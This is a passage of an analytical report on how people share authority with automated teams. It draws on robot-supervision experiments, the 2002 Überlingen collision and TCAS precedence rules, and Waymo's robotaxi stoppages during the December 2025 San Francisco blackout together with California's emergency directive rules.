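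One person can supervise far more robots if each needs less attention. ZME Science reports on a study that concluded one person can deploy a swarm of 100 mixed robots on real-world missions. The peak at about six robots therefore applies to the robot-by-robot control that Crandall and colleagues tested, not to human supervision in general.

### Taking over a robot

An operator can take direct control of one robot instead of changing the plan. *Should we get involved?* (2025) compares two ways of doing this in a simulated team that decommissions nuclear sites. In "human collaboration", the operator steers a robot through the task it already has. In "human intervention", the operator takes the robot away for a different purpose, so its task fails and the team has to reassign that task. The operator was a software agent, so no people took part.

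The simulation gives each robot a chance of failing at its task:

chance of failure = (accumulated radiation dose + task difficulty) / 200

Collaboration with an operator cuts a task's difficulty to a third. A robot with a dose of 20 and a task of difficulty 60 would have a 40% chance of failure on its own, but 20% with the operator at the controls. The one-third figure is an assumption, not a measurement.

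The study ran each combination of conditions 40 times, with teams of four, six, eight and ten robots. Compared with no human involvement, collaboration shortened completion times and reduced failed tasks by an average of 2.8, while intervention lengthened completion times and increased failed tasks by 9.1.

Both results largely follow from the definitions. Robots that fail less often have less work to repeat, and taking a robot off its task makes that task fail. The simulation also left out the operator's workload and mistakes, which the paper suggests adding in future work.

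The paper recommends avoiding human intervention where possible, but this is too broad for overrides in general. The simulation counts the task the robot abandoned as a failure and leaves out the value of what the operator wanted it to do instead. If an operator pulled a robot away from stacking barrels to help an injured worker, the simulation would record only the failed stacking task. Its results are more useful as an estimate of how much a takeover hinders the rest of the team.

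The simulation's results are compatible with those of the vehicle experiment, in which participants changed the team's list of tasks and left the driving to the vehicles. The simulation found no significant overall difference between central allocation and auctions in failed tasks or completion time. However, even its auctions depended on a central program to announce the tasks and choose the winners, so the comparison is weak evidence about teams that can negotiate without a centre.

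### Giving a swarm time to settle

A sensible command can still do harm if it comes too soon after the previous one. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, studied this problem in a swarm, a large group of simple robots that coordinate with their neighbours. They use "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm may perform better if the operator leaves it alone for a while after a command. The older idea of "neglect tolerance", a measure of how long an operator can ignore a robot before performance suffers, instead assumes that a neglected robot gets steadily worse, so the operator should return as soon as possible.

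In the experiment, the operator sent 40 simulated robots a direction of travel. Each robot misread the direction by a random amount, then corrected its heading every two seconds by averaging it with its neighbours' headings. Suppose three robots move in a line, each senses only the robots next to it, and their headings are 30 degrees left, 10 degrees right and 50 degrees right of the intended direction. After one round of averaging, the headings are 10 degrees left, 10 degrees right and 30 degrees right. After two rounds, they are 0, 10 and 20 degrees right.

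The outer robots' headings now differ by 20 degrees, down from 80. A new command would bring back the errors, and the robots would have to start averaging again. But waiting won't correct the group's heading, which is settling 10 degrees to the right of the one the operator wanted.

Twenty-one people used the swarm to look for 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. Participants worked under three conditions. In one, messages arrived immediately. In another, they took 10 seconds each way, so the operator waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. The third had the same delay, but the display predicted where the robots would be.

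| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands issued | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a delay, operators gave fewer commands and the swarm had a higher connectivity score, meaning that the robots were more closely linked to their neighbours. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence. But operators found the most targets when there was no delay, even though they interrupted the swarm most often, so the experiment does not establish that waiting improved the search.

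The delay also left the operator with an outdated view of the swarm, which could explain the lost targets. The predictive display corrected much of this problem. Operators using it gave about a third fewer commands than they did without a delay, and the number of targets they found was not significantly different. Many of the extra commands may therefore have achieved little.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues later proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014) that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to send a command. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015) that people can learn to approximate the best timing, and that displays showing how much the robots agree can help. Software could also delay a new heading until the swarm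 has settled, but a stop command would have to bypass the delay.

Auctions also take time to settle. The four vehicles reached agreement so quickly that a prompt every 30 seconds was unlikely to interrupt their bidding. On a slower network, an operator who kept changing the tasks could prevent the robots from finishing an auction.

### People who would rather let the robot decide

Some people do not want the work that comes with authority over a team. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues expected people to prefer having some say over who did which task. Twenty-four participants each worked with a human assistant and a robot to fetch and build eight kits of Lego parts. The robot could fetch kits but not build them. Each participant tried allocating every task, choosing only their own tasks,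 and letting the robot allocate them all. The robot decided the order of the work in all three cases.

| Average time in seconds | Person allocates all tasks | Person chooses own tasks | Robot allocates all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 315 | 108 | 30 |
| Assembly | 582 | 564 | 520 |
| Total | 897 | 672 | 550 |

Letting the robot allocate all the tasks saved 347 seconds compared with having participants allocate them, and 285 of those seconds came from faster planning. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it did all the allocation, and least willing when they had to do it themselves. When they had a choice, they gave themselves over 10% more work than the robot gave them.

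Gombolay and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a person in the robot's role and secretly used the same scheduling software. This person's level of authority affected participants' ratings less than the robot's had. The preference for ceding control may therefore be partly specific to robots.

The participants came from around a university campus, had no jobs at stake, and each worked with the team for only 90 minutes. Factory workers who expect to share their work with a robot for years may feel differently. The task also favoured the robot, because its software had all the rules and data on how long each team member would take. Participants had little to add to that information, whereas those in the vehicle experiment could see distant areas that the planner ignored. Leaving allocation to software can help a team when the software has the relevant information, but can hurt it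 when people can see something the software leaves out.

Some participants suggested a compromise in which the robot would "assign tasks but allow the person to override them" if they felt overwhelmed or bored. Gombolay and colleagues did not test this arrangement. It would spare people most of the planning, but they would still have to follow the robot's plan closely enough to notice when it needed changing.

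## The Überlingen collision: a controller against two coordinated machines

An operator who overrules a team of machines needs to know what the machines have already agreed among themselves. On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller in Zurich did not know this, and two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Computers on the two aircraft had agreed that one would climb and the other descend, but the controller was telling the first aircraft's crew to descend. Although both aircraft had pilots, the case resembles a robot team with an outside operator.

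A Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles.

### How two aircraft agree on a manoeuvre

Each aircraft carried TCAS, a traffic alert and collision avoidance system that works without any equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. From successive replies, the computer works out how fast the other aircraft is approaching. Once a second, it recalculates how long the two have until they are closest, which for aircraft on a collision course is roughly

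time left = distance / closing speed

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the TCAS warning thresholds for aircraft above 20,000 feet. With 48 seconds left, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which calls out "traffic, traffic" and marks the other aircraft on a display. The crew should look for the aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre, but not do so yet. With 35 seconds left, if the aircraft would still pass too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, usually at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS does not fly the aircraft, so a pilot must switch off the autopilot and follow the instruction.

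The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots. The traffic advisory came when they were 9.9 nautical miles apart, or 50 seconds at that speed, and the resolution advisory at 7.1 nautical miles, or 36 seconds.

A resolution advisory helps only if the two aircraft do not both climb or both descend. Each computer therefore sends its chosen direction to the other through the transponder, and the second to choose takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification code changes its choice. This is a very simple form of negotiated authority. At Überlingen, the advisories directed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so neither aircraft had to cross the other's altitude to comply.

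### The last minute

The times below are in UTC and come from the BFU's reconstruction. Some of the distances are interpolated from the Tupolev's TCAS records.

| Time | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller begins ordering the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | The order ends, and TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
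| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute and expected to have to avoid it. The controller took almost eight seconds to give his order, and before he had finished, the instructor in command told the pilot flying to descend. The pilot pushed the control column forward at 21:34:56, according to the main report, although the BFU's appendix puts the start of the descent two seconds earlier. The crew were already committed to descending when TCAS told them to climb.

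A third pilot, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. At 21:35:02 the pilot flying pulled the column back, and the rate of descent stopped increasing. A second later the controller repeated his order, which ended the discussion, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The third pilot mentioned the advisory again eight seconds before the collision.

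The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot within two seconds of the resolution advisory and reached the required rate of descent within 12 seconds. When TCAS issued an advisory to descend faster, he followed that too. The BFU concluded that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly.

Either instruction alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. Had the Boeing stayed level at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have descended to about 1,100 feet below it. Had both crews followed TCAS, the aircraft would have been at least 1,200 feet apart, assuming each took 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, as the Boeing did. In the remaining 24 seconds, one would have climbed another 600 feet and the other descended another 600. In a statement the BFU published with its report, Switzerland cited a simulation that also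 found the first advisories would have ensured safe separation.

Both aircraft descended at similar rates and were never far apart in height. The Tupolev had begun its descent more quickly, and the recorded altitudes suggest it was slightly lower by the time the Boeing received the advisory to descend faster, so the faster descent brought the Boeing closer to it. TCAS coordinates the first advisories between aircraft, but not these follow-up ones.

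### What the controller could not see

The controller's radar display updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned level, which was within normal tolerance. The next update, which showed the descent, came eight seconds before the collision. TCAS had no automatic link to the ground, so he could learn about a resolution advisory only if a crew reported it.

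The Boeing's crew made their report 23 seconds after the advisory. The captain had first been busy flying the aircraft alone, and then the controller's exchange with the Tupolev occupied the radio frequency. The order that contradicted TCAS therefore helped block the message that would have exposed the contradiction. By the time the report came, the controller had moved to another workstation to guide a delayed Airbus on a different frequency, and he did not hear it. He had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, so he thought he had solved the problem.

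He had also given the Tupolev's crew misleading information. He told them the other aircraft was to their right, at two o'clock, when it was to their left, at ten o'clock. He gave its altitude as 36,000 feet when it had left that level. The instructor looked for it ahead and to the right but did not find it.

With better equipment and staffing, controllers could have resolved the conflict before TCAS had to act. Maintenance work on the Zurich centre's systems that night had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen. That alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. An audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room noticed it. Technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert at 21:33:24, and staff there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich without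 getting through. They did not contact the aircraft directly because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other had to cover two workstations, and a fault in the backup telephone system delayed him further as he tried to arrange the Airbus's landing. The BFU calculated that 21:33:49 was the latest he could order the Tupolev down and still keep the prescribed separation. He gave the order a minute later. Zurich's conditions for letting one controller work alone, which the BFU reprinted, included working communications and a working visual alert.

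Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, faults the investigators for saying too little about risk assessment before such maintenance. The criticism has some merit, because the work removed several safeguards at once and nobody had checked which ones a lone controller would still have. But the maintenance explains only why the aircraft came so close, not why one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

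### Rules that pointed both ways

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had guidance on such conflicts before the collision. Training material from 1997 advised pilots to follow the resolution advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, as ICAO (2002) reminded its member states in a letter two months after the accident. One of its technical annexes also warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. However, its main operating procedures said the system was there to "assist" pilots and left them free to use their best judgement.

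The Tupolev's manual contained the same confusion. It prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but it also described correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but told pilots they must follow its resolution advisories. Flight International reported that the Russian crew had been taught to put the controller first and the Boeing's crew to put TCAS first. The manuals quoted by the BFU suggest that the Russian position was less clear-cut, since a pilot could have cited the same manual for either choice.

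The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS, and it said that none of its pilots had received a real advisory in flight.

A contribution to FlightGlobal argued that ICAO's existing rules gave the controller's instruction precedence because TCAS was meant for regions without air traffic control, or for times when control had broken down. The BFU rejected this view of the system's purpose and described TCAS as the last line of defence, which acts only after other means of separation have failed. An advisory during normal air traffic control is therefore evidence that the controller's plan may already have gone wrong.

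Russia disputed part of the BFU's account in a statement that the BFU printed without comment. It said the Tupolev's crew could not have followed the advisory to climb because they were already down to 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above, at 36,000. The timeline weakens this defence, because the Tupolev was still close to 36,000 feet when TCAS first issued the advisory and reached 35,500 feet about 20 seconds later. The argument is stronger for the last seconds, when the crew might have thought a sudden climb would take them straight into the other aircraft. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller's orders to the Tupolev on the shared frequency and had a real chance to avoid the collision. To do so, they would have had to work out within seconds that the orders concerned the aircraft they were avoiding, and then disobey their own advisory,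 which was based on the other crew following theirs.

### A near-collision in Japan, and a rule of precedence

A similar conflict had occurred over Japan on 31 January 2001. According to FlightGlobal, a Boeing 747 was descending with the controller's permission, and its pilot ignored an advisory to climb. The pilot of the other aircraft, a DC-10, followed an advisory to descend. The pilots could see each other's aircraft. The DC-10's pilot reversed his manoeuvre, the 747's pilot steepened his descent, and the aircraft missed each other by about 10 metres. The violent manoeuvres injured people on board.

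Japan's investigators published their report in July 2002, the same month as the Überlingen collision, and called on ICAO to clarify the procedures. ICAO uses the name ACAS for systems such as TCAS. Its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) noted that in both cases a controller's instruction had conflicted with a resolution advisory, and a crew had manoeuvred against the advisory. ICAO reasoned that a controller may not know an advisory exists, and that an aircraft manoeuvring against its own advisory may be moving towards the other aircraft's escape route.

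ICAO amended its operating procedures in 2003. From 27 November 2003, a related standard required airlines' operations manuals to cover collision-avoidance policy, procedures and training. EUROCONTROL (2007) quotes the central instruction on resolution advisories (RAs): "Pilots shall follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre.

This gives the two onboard computers priority over the controller, but only for a narrow purpose. A crew may leave their assigned altitude in response to a resolution advisory, but not a traffic advisory. A resolution advisory changes only the aircraft's vertical movement, and under the amended procedures reproduced by ICAO, crews should deviate no further than necessary. Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line* explains that warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground rank above a resolution advisory,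 because a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft could otherwise cause a different crash.

TCAS's priority is also brief. Once it announces that the aircraft are clear of conflict, the crew must promptly return to the controller's last instruction and report that they are doing so. During the manoeuvre, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others that the manoeuvre affects. His responsibility resumes when he acknowledges the crew's report that they are back on their assigned course, or when they accept a new one. This override has a much clearer end than an operator's bid that stays in force after the radio fails.

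The controller, in turn, must not alter the aircraft's flight path once a pilot reports a resolution advisory. ICAO already had this rule before Überlingen, but a controller who had not heard the report would not know to follow it. In 2003 ICAO listed automatic transmission of advisories to the ground as a subject for further study, and the BFU recommended developing it, according to the summary *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*. Such a link would help a controller know when to stay silent, but the controller would still be too slow to replace TCAS because each spoken order takes several seconds.

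### When an advisory is wrong or ignored

TCAS also has incomplete information about nearby aircraft. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is missing or switched off, and it cannot issue a resolution advisory against one that does not report its altitude. Airliners carry only one TCAS computer, and the rules at the time of the accident allowed them to fly for up to ten days with it broken. The precedence rule therefore cannot replace air traffic control.

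FlightGlobal reports Eurocontrol's warning that advisories can also seem illogical or unnecessary to pilots when aircraft are converging both horizontally and vertically. Eurocontrol still told pilots to comply. Even a crew told to climb when already near their maximum altitude should climb a little if they can, and should not descend.

The strongest objection is that following TCAS can be dangerous when only one crew does so. The Boeing's captain followed his advisory and flew into the path of an aircraft whose crew had not followed theirs. In Japan, the DC-10's pilot helped to prevent a collision by abandoning his advisory. He could see the 747 and judge its movement, which gave him information that TCAS had not used. The crews at Überlingen saw only lights on a dark night, and the BFU found that they could not have safely judged the other aircraft's altitude and course by eye. It concluded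 that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS provides. That conclusion is convincing for night flights at high speed, but less so for crews with a clear view in daylight.

Letting pilots choose freely would not solve the problem, because each would have to guess whether the other would obey, and a wrong guess by either could bring the aircraft together. If everyone follows a fixed rule, nobody has to guess. EUROCONTROL describes a later case in which the controller's orders to an Airbus A320 and a Boeing 737 contradicted the TCAS advisories in both aircraft. Both crews followed TCAS and reported it, and the controller gave no further instructions. At their closest, the aircraft were 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. The procedure worked as ICAO intended under similar pressure, although one case does not establish how often it does.

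Better software can also account for crews who disobey an advisory. Both aircraft at Überlingen carried TCAS version 7, which could reverse its advisories, swapping which aircraft should climb and which should descend. It did so only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory, at least four remained before the predicted collision, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and the reversal was predicted to produce a larger gap than the original plan. These conditions prevented frequent reversals, which would have made crews distrust the system.

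At Überlingen, the conditions for a reversal were never met because the aircraft stayed so close in height as they descended together. TCAS kept instructing the Tupolev to climb while it was descending. A later version, 7.1, checks whether each aircraft is following its advisory. If one is not, the system can reverse the instruction to the aircraft that is complying and change the other's to match. In a case like Überlingen, it could have told the Boeing to climb and let the Tupolev continue down. The European Union required airliners in its airspace to have this version from December 2015. Coordination between the computers now depends less on both crews following their advisories, but a reversal still needs time, and it fails if the crew that ignored its first advisory begins to follow it at the same moment.

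### Aircraft without pilots on board

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for larger uncrewed aircraft. The standards organisations RTCA and EUROCAE published its technical standard in 2020. Its designers computed in advance which manoeuvre gives the best expected balance between avoiding collisions and avoiding unnecessary alerts in each situation. It can recommend turns as well as climbs and descents, and it coordinates with TCAS on crewed aircraft so that the two systems do not direct both aircraft in the same vertical direction.

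A published standard does not oblige operators to fit the equipment. ICAO's operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights apply from November 2026. In busy airspace, the rule of precedence matters as much for these aircraft as for airliners, because a crew following its advisory relies on the uncrewed aircraft to follow the opposite one.

The main difference is that an uncrewed aircraft can carry out an advisory automatically, which avoids the delay of a radio link and keeps working if the link fails. No instructor in the cockpit can then decide to trust the controller instead. But a remote pilot who could cancel the manoeuvre might repeat the Zurich controller's mistake, with an old picture of the traffic and no view out of the window. A safer design would let the remote pilot cancel an advisory only for reasons the collision avoidance computer cannot take into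 account, such as damage to the aircraft, and would immediately tell the other aircraft that the agreed manoeuvre had been cancelled.

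## Robotaxis: remote advice, fleet orders and emergency directives

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. Passengers choose the destination, and software steers, brakes and decides when to cross an intersection. People elsewhere can advise the car, stop it or send it home. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and robotaxis operated by Waymo stopped in the streets while they waited for human advice.

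### Four ways to instruct a driverless car

When a Waymo car's software is unsure how to proceed, it contacts a remote operations team. According to Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the remote staff do not take control of the car. They send it a signal about the safest action, after which it "typically proceeds", so a car could perhaps decline. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the power outage, also suggests this by describing the remote answer as a "confirmation check" on the car's own choice, but it does not specify whether the car must follow the answer.

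A car has good reason to decline some advice. A remote assistant might see an empty intersection and tell the car to go just before a cyclist rides into it. The car's sensors can detect the cyclist, while the assistant's view is slightly out of date, as the Zurich controller's radar display was. But a car that rejects too much advice can get stuck. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the cars in San Francisco might have found none of the available advice acceptable, though Waymo later gave a different explanation. A sensible division would have the assistant interpret the situation, such as whether a traffic light is dead, and the car decide when it is safe to move.

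California's rules give remote staff more power to stop a car than to make it go. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote assistant as someone who can give a car "information or advice" or revised goals but does not drive it. The rules may therefore let a car reject advice to move, but the assistant must be able to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there.

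Keeping a car still can matter as much as stopping it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes an October 2023 crash involving Cruise, another robotaxi company. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, but then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

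Waymo can also send one order to its whole fleet. During the blackout it directed its cars to "pull over and park appropriately", and Waymo's account mentions no option for a car to refuse. The order replaced each car's goal, but the car's software still had to find a suitable place to stop and carry out the manoeuvre.

Public officials can now issue an emergency directive requiring a company to send its cars such a fleet order. The company may not decline, and California's rules give the cars no separate right to refuse, although their software still has to find a safe way to comply.

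A police officer or firefighter at the car may also have a manual override, which can immobilise the car or move it. The override only works as intended if the car cannot decline the command. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires any car with an override system to let police officers and firefighters use it in an emergency. Waymo's account does not describe such a control on its cars, though the company says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to interact with the cars.

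### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The power cut began with a substation fire and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios, but it is unclear how many were on the road at the time.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns crossing. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested a confirmation check before crossing. With so many signals out, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and other drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five Waymo cars at the traffic light outside his apartment.

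According to the California State Assembly paper, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Those stops add up to at least 53 hours. If they all happened at dark signals, the fleet made about one long stop for every four or five signals it crossed. The true rate was probably lower, because ordinary traffic jams would have caused some of the stops.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved out of the way, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie then heard that the cars were blocking emergency vehicles. He called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the whole fleet to be taken off the road immediately. He later said the company had complied.

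Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. In its account, Waymo linked the pause to the city's request that residents stay off the streets and did not mention the mayor's call. The cars first parked, then returned to their depots in waves to avoid all rejoining traffic at once. Waymo said most passengers had finished their trips by then. Tow truck operators, however, reported that they had spent hours towing Waymo cars.

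Outside experts at first suspected that the power cut had disabled the mobile phone network and cut the cars off from their remote staff. Smith considered both this and a badly managed queue of requests as possible causes. Three days after the blackout, Waymo published an explanation that supports the second possibility. The company is the only source for this explanation and did not address the state of the phone network, so a lost connection may still have contributed to some of the stops.

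### When requests arrive faster than answers

Waymo has not given the size of its remote staff or the number of requests in its account, so the following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose 40 people each take 30 seconds to deal with a request. Together they clear 80 a minute. If 100 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 requests are waiting. A car that asks at that point waits for the 600 ahead of it:

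600 / 80 = 7.5 minutes

The staff handle only 20 fewer requests a minute than arrive, but the backlog keeps growing. A company could respond to the 600 waiting requests in several ways.

| Change after half an hour | Requests cleared per minute | Requests arriving per minute | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | Grows by 20 a minute |
| Ten more staff | 100 | 100 | Stays at 600 |
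| Each answer takes 20 seconds | 120 | 100 | Clears in 30 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 80 | 50 | Clears in 20 minutes |

Hiring enough people to match the new demand would cut the wait only from 7.5 minutes to 6, and the queue would never clear. Reducing the number of questions works better, and a company can do that with a software update, but it cannot train ten more people during a blackout.

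The illustration leaves out that a car waiting for an answer does not usually send another request, so requests slow down as more of the fleet stops. Suppose the 100 requests a minute come from 1,000 cars that each send one every ten minutes. Once 200 cars are waiting, the other 800 send only 80 requests a minute, which the staff can handle. The queue levels off there, with a wait of two and a half minutes, but a fifth of the fleet is stopped in the street.

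Those stationary cars can create further requests by blocking other cars. If the jams made each moving car request help twice as often, the queue would grow to 600 cars before leveling off, and the wait would again be 7.5 minutes. Smith similarly warned that poor management of requests could produce "spiraling delays" worse than the shortage of staff would suggest.

The operator who supervised eight rescue robots in Crandall and colleagues' experiment could have left two of them outside. Waymo's remote staff could not hold cars back in this way, because the cars were already on the road when they began to need help.

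### A failure of software or of management

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout were an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. The blackout did not appear to him to expose a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

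Koopman's distinction between software and management is less clear than it seems. The cars' software generated the requests, but it was following a cautious policy that Waymo had adopted in its early days and that had worked in smaller outages. The policy was reasonable for a small fleet, but it became dangerous as the workload it created grew with the number of cars and dark signals, even though no individual car behaved differently.

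His advice to stop earlier is sounder. A company could choose a limit in advance, such as a two-minute wait for remote advice, and refuse new passengers once the wait reached it. In the illustration with steady arrivals, that would happen after eight minutes, when 160 requests were waiting. Cars already carrying passengers could finish their trips, and the rest could park before the streets filled up. The limit would sometimes trigger during a brief surge and cost the company a few fares, but if the company pauses too late, its cars can block ambulances.

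Missy Cummings, who led the experiment with four simulated vehicles and later advised the US road safety regulator, argued that the problem was foreseeable. "This is not an edge case," she told Axios, noting that California often loses power. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Unlike tests of one car at a time, such a drill could test the remote staff's capacity as well as the cars.

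Waymo responded with an update that gives the cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". It is also revising its confirmation policy to suit the size of its fleet, improving its emergency procedures with the mayor's office and expanding its training for first responders. The changes it listed do not include more remote staff or a better way to rank the cars' requests.

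Asking fewer questions is the most promising of these changes if the human answers rarely mattered. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cars asked for confirmation 2,000 times during a blackout and staff told them not to go in 1% of cases. The check would have prevented 20 unsafe crossings and caused 2,000 delays. If staff had approved every crossing, the check would only have caused delays. Waymo has not given this percentage in its account, so an outsider cannot tell how much safety the company is giving up for speed.

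### Cars that block one another

Smith was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He argued that freeing them might require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult when a company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a system.

The order in which staff answer requests can make this worse. Suppose three cars on a side street have requested permission to cross an intersection, and a fourth then stops in the middle of it and requests help. Staff who answer in order of arrival first spend 90 seconds on the three cars, none of which can move. By the time the fourth car drives off, those answers may be out of date and the three cars may have to send new requests. If the software could detect which car was blocking the others, it could put that car's request first.

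Other jams have no such obvious starting point. Four cars can each block the exit that the next one needs, so none can go forward and at least one must back up. Remote staff could choose which one backs up if they saw all four on one screen. The cars could also choose among themselves, for example by bidding according to how much space each has behind it. Even an arbitrary rule would work, such as the TCAS rule that the aircraft with the higher identification code changes direction.

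Coordination could also cut the number of questions, because once a person has confirmed that a signal is dark, every other car approaching it could use the same answer. But a mistaken answer would spread just as easily, and a correct one can soon become wrong. During the blackout, police officers began directing traffic at some intersections, and a car that still treated such an intersection as a four-way stop might have driven against an officer's signals. Shared answers would therefore need to expire quickly, and each car would have to check them against its own sensor data.

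Waymo's outage update provides some of this shared knowledge centrally, but Waymo has not described it as a way to decide which car moves first. Robotaxis also cannot direct the human drivers around them, however well they coordinate with each other. In San Francisco, those drivers also had to cope with thousands of dark traffic signals, so better coordination among the robotaxis would have reduced the jams but not eliminated them.

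The blackout also raises the question of what counts as a safe state. California uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip should not continue. A car standing in the middle of an intersection could arguably meet that definition. Hundreds of cars stopped this way can close a city's streets, though one is usually just a nuisance. Smith has pushed for the engineering definition of the term to include a minimum standard, and has argued that a car may deserve a lower automation rating if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. The California DMV requires companies to describe how a car will stop safely after a system failure, including how it will move out of traffic "to the extent practicable".

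### California's emergency directives

Before the blackout, California legislators had already decided to give officials power over robotaxi fleets. They passed AB 1777 in 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The DMV adopted the detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions for cars and other vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds apply from 1 July 2026.

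The rules call a directive an "emergency geofencing message", after the term for a virtual boundary on a map. The California DMV lets any "emergency response official" send one, including dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and emergency medical staff. The official can identify the area by address, intersection or coordinates and use any commonly available means of communication. An emergency can be a sudden threat to life, property or essential public services, so a blackout like San Francisco's would probably qualify.

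Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. The order lasts as long as the official specifies, and the official can extend it.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's order, not to the cars' departure. If a fire captain sends a message at 2:00 and the company instructs its cars at 2:01, it has met the deadline even if one car is still inside the area at 2:15. An earlier, stricter draft by California DMV (2025) would have prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the public agency allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond the 2024 law. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department agreed and adopted the law's wording instead.

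California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), obscures the difference. One passage states that any car already inside the area "must exit", while a later summary gives the narrower duty to direct the fleet. The announcement also warns that violations could lead to the restriction or suspension of a company's permit. A company therefore has a strong reason to make its cars obey, even though the two-minute rule only requires it to instruct them.

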